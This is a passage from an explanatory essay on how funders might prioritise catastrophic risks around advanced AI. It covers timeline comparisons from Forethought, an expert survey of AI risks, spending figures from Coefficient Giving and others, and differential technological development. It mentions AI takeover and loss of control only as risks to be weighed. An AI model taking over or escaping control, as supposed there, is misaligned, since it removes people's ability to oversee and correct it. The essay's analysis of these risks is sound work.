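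The scores also apply only to the next unit of effort. As funders give more to work on the highest-scoring danger, the best projects become fully funded and the score falls, so even a funder who trusted the table would usually end up supporting work on several dangers.

The time before takeoff begins matters as well as the length of the takeoff. If a one-year takeoff began six years from now, a country could still finish a five-year building programme beforehand.

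### Short and long timelines

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, questions whether it is obvious that people should concentrate on the possibility that AI automates its own development very soon. The argument for doing so is that the danger would be greater and few would be ready. The note compares how much good a given effort would do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

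The value of preventing AI takeover depends partly on how good the future would be without a takeover. Taylor estimates that this future would be worth 29% more if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, and MacAskill estimates 54% more. By these estimates, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

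They think experienced researchers who can start immediately may well manage that, and should focus on short timelines. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before new organisations have grown. With more time, funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers. Work on other problems, such as preventing coups, is more valuable when AI takeover is less likely, because its benefits are lost if AI takes over. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that people doing this work focus on longer timelines.

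Their estimates also imply a ranking of two other kinds of catastrophe, assuming AI doesn't take over. One is "extreme concentration of power", in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. The other consists mainly of wars and biological attacks that cause extinction or leave the long-term future worse.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Extreme concentration of power within about a century | Other catastrophes within about a century |
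|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20–24% | 1.5–3% |
| 2035 | 14–20% | 3–4% |
| 2045 | 20–25% | 4.5–5% |

The other catastrophes are largely state risks, so they become more likely on longer timelines, but concentration of power is still several times as likely as they are in every row. MacAskill and Taylor call many of these numbers guesses and say they could easily have ordered the timelines differently on another day. The gap between the two columns is large enough to remain despite considerable error, but it reflects their focus on the long-term future. A pandemic that killed ten million people might hardly count in the table, while a health ministry would rightly treat it as one of the worst events it could face.

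### What experts rank highest

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks over the five years to late 2030. The experts answered in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasoning. These were the five risks with the highest average severity if organisations took no further steps to reduce them:

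| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 | Chance with practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | at least 5% |

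The severity scores are practically tied, and the confidence intervals for the chances of catastrophe overlap. When the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, no risk appeared on more than 27% of their lists. The survey shows broad alarm much more clearly than an order of priority. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that most risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable, which is an argument for spending more in total.

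The categories are a bigger problem for anyone choosing between cyberattacks and pandemics, because "weapons and cyberattacks" includes both. The definition of catastrophe is also broad, covering a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or severe harm to something like democracy. A single cyberattack might meet the financial threshold without killing anyone. This probably explains part of the gap between the 21% here and the much lower forecasts of an engineered epidemic.

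Practical measures lowered the estimates most for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, by about ten points each. That might mean these risks are easier to reduce, or only that their estimates started higher. Saeri and colleagues say they can't tell which from their survey.

Leaders of AI companies seem to agree more in private. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost all of those its journalists ask name a fast-spreading engineered pathogen as the AI risk that worries them most, though it adds that this scenario isn't likely. Even the danger that most deserves fear may not be the best use of the next dollar, because that also depends on how much additional spending would reduce the risk.

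### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving's spending on both AI safety and biosecurity has grown very quickly, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| Year | AI safety and security | Biosecurity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 to 1 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 to 1 |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected for the year | over $150 million so far | about 6.7 to 1 |

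The two figures for 2026 cover different periods, so the last ratio is rough. Still, total spending has grown nearly sixfold while the split has changed little. This fits the equal-factor argument if the funder thought both risks had grown by about the same factor. But the funder may not reason this way, because a shortage of staff also limits how much it can give.

Cotra's estimates would make the AI risk 12 times as large as the biological risk, but AI gets only about six times as much money. Under the budget rule at the start of this section, that split would fit a funder who thinks money reduces biological risk twice as easily as AI risk. Coefficient Giving doesn't claim to use such a rule, and other funders' spending matters too.

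One of its teams plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across timelines. It also argues that money today is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and expand. This complements Forethought's view that funders can do more on longer timelines, since those organisations have to exist before funders can give them much larger sums. In biology, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals Biosecurity* (2026) names mirror bacteria and viruses engineered with AI tools as possible sources of some of the biggest risks to humanity.

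The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit arm, has initially committed $25 billion to two programmes, one on curing diseases and one on "AI resilience". The total doesn't show how much will go to preventing catastrophes. Wojciech Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that in April the foundation announced its first $100 million of grants for medical research. Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* reports that biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety are among the first four areas the resilience programme will fund.

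80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, influences where people work more than where money goes. In 2025 it announced that it would focus mainly on helping the arrival of human-level AI go well. This focus is closer to the alignment-first position than either funder's spending is, though it covers more than alignment.

### Paying for what AI won't speed up

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. As a guide to spending, it favours projects that bring a defence forward without bringing the danger forward too. An intelligence explosion changes which projects do this best.

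Suppose two projects cost the same. One would save two years of research on a better air filter, and the other would save one year of installing filters. At today's pace, the research project is twice as good. If AI makes research ten times faster but can't speed up installation, the research project saves about ten weeks. The installation project still saves a year, so it is five times as good.

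For almost any danger, a faster research loop makes it more valuable to start slow physical and political work now and leave more of the thinking for AI to do later. Alignment is a partial exception, because people need to understand enough of it to judge what automated researchers produce. This change in timing supports premise 5, that priorities should change, more firmly than any ranking of the dangers does, because a ranking depends on takeoff speed and on numbers that nobody knows well.

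It can be hard to speed up defence without also speeding up attack. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* doubts that anyone could advance biology while keeping people ignorant of exactly the facts needed to engineer a pathogen. Protective equipment avoids much of this problem. An attacker learns almost nothing from a mask factory, while research on how viruses escape immunity could help both sides.

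Some AI tools could also be developed sooner. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose speeding up tools that improve judgement, help groups cooperate or address particular risks. Funders could pay for the data and computing power these tools need and make the tools easier to adopt. Even a small head start could be decisive if it put a tool in use just before the danger it addresses arrives.

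### Work that serves several dangers

One AI model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so safeguards on the model can reduce many risks at once, as Saeri and colleagues point out. Better security for model weights helps stop thieves from removing those safeguards. Defences against pathogens work whether a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an AI system caused the outbreak. Better government decisions could help with all of these dangers, and with ones nobody has foreseen.

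For the last of these, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise each advance may look too small to justify a response. Agreeing on a sign would take little effort, though companies and governments might argue about whether the threshold had been reached.

In the worked example, a project that removed 1% of every risk would score 0.66 in the one-year takeoff, slightly more than work on loss of control. In the ten-year takeoff it would score 0.42, less than work on pandemics or mirror life. If the two takeoffs were equally likely, it would average 0.54, more than work on any single danger. Broad work is therefore most attractive to a funder who is very unsure how fast the takeoff will be.

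The 1% figure is the weak point, because it is hard to measure how much catastrophic risk disappears when officials get better advice, whereas engineers can measure how much virus a filter removes from a room. Safeguards on leading models do nothing about open models people have already downloaded, and a single flaw in a shared safeguard could expose everyone to several dangers at once. Even a funder who prefers broad work should therefore pay for some defences that would still work if those safeguards failed, such as masks, filters and offline backups.
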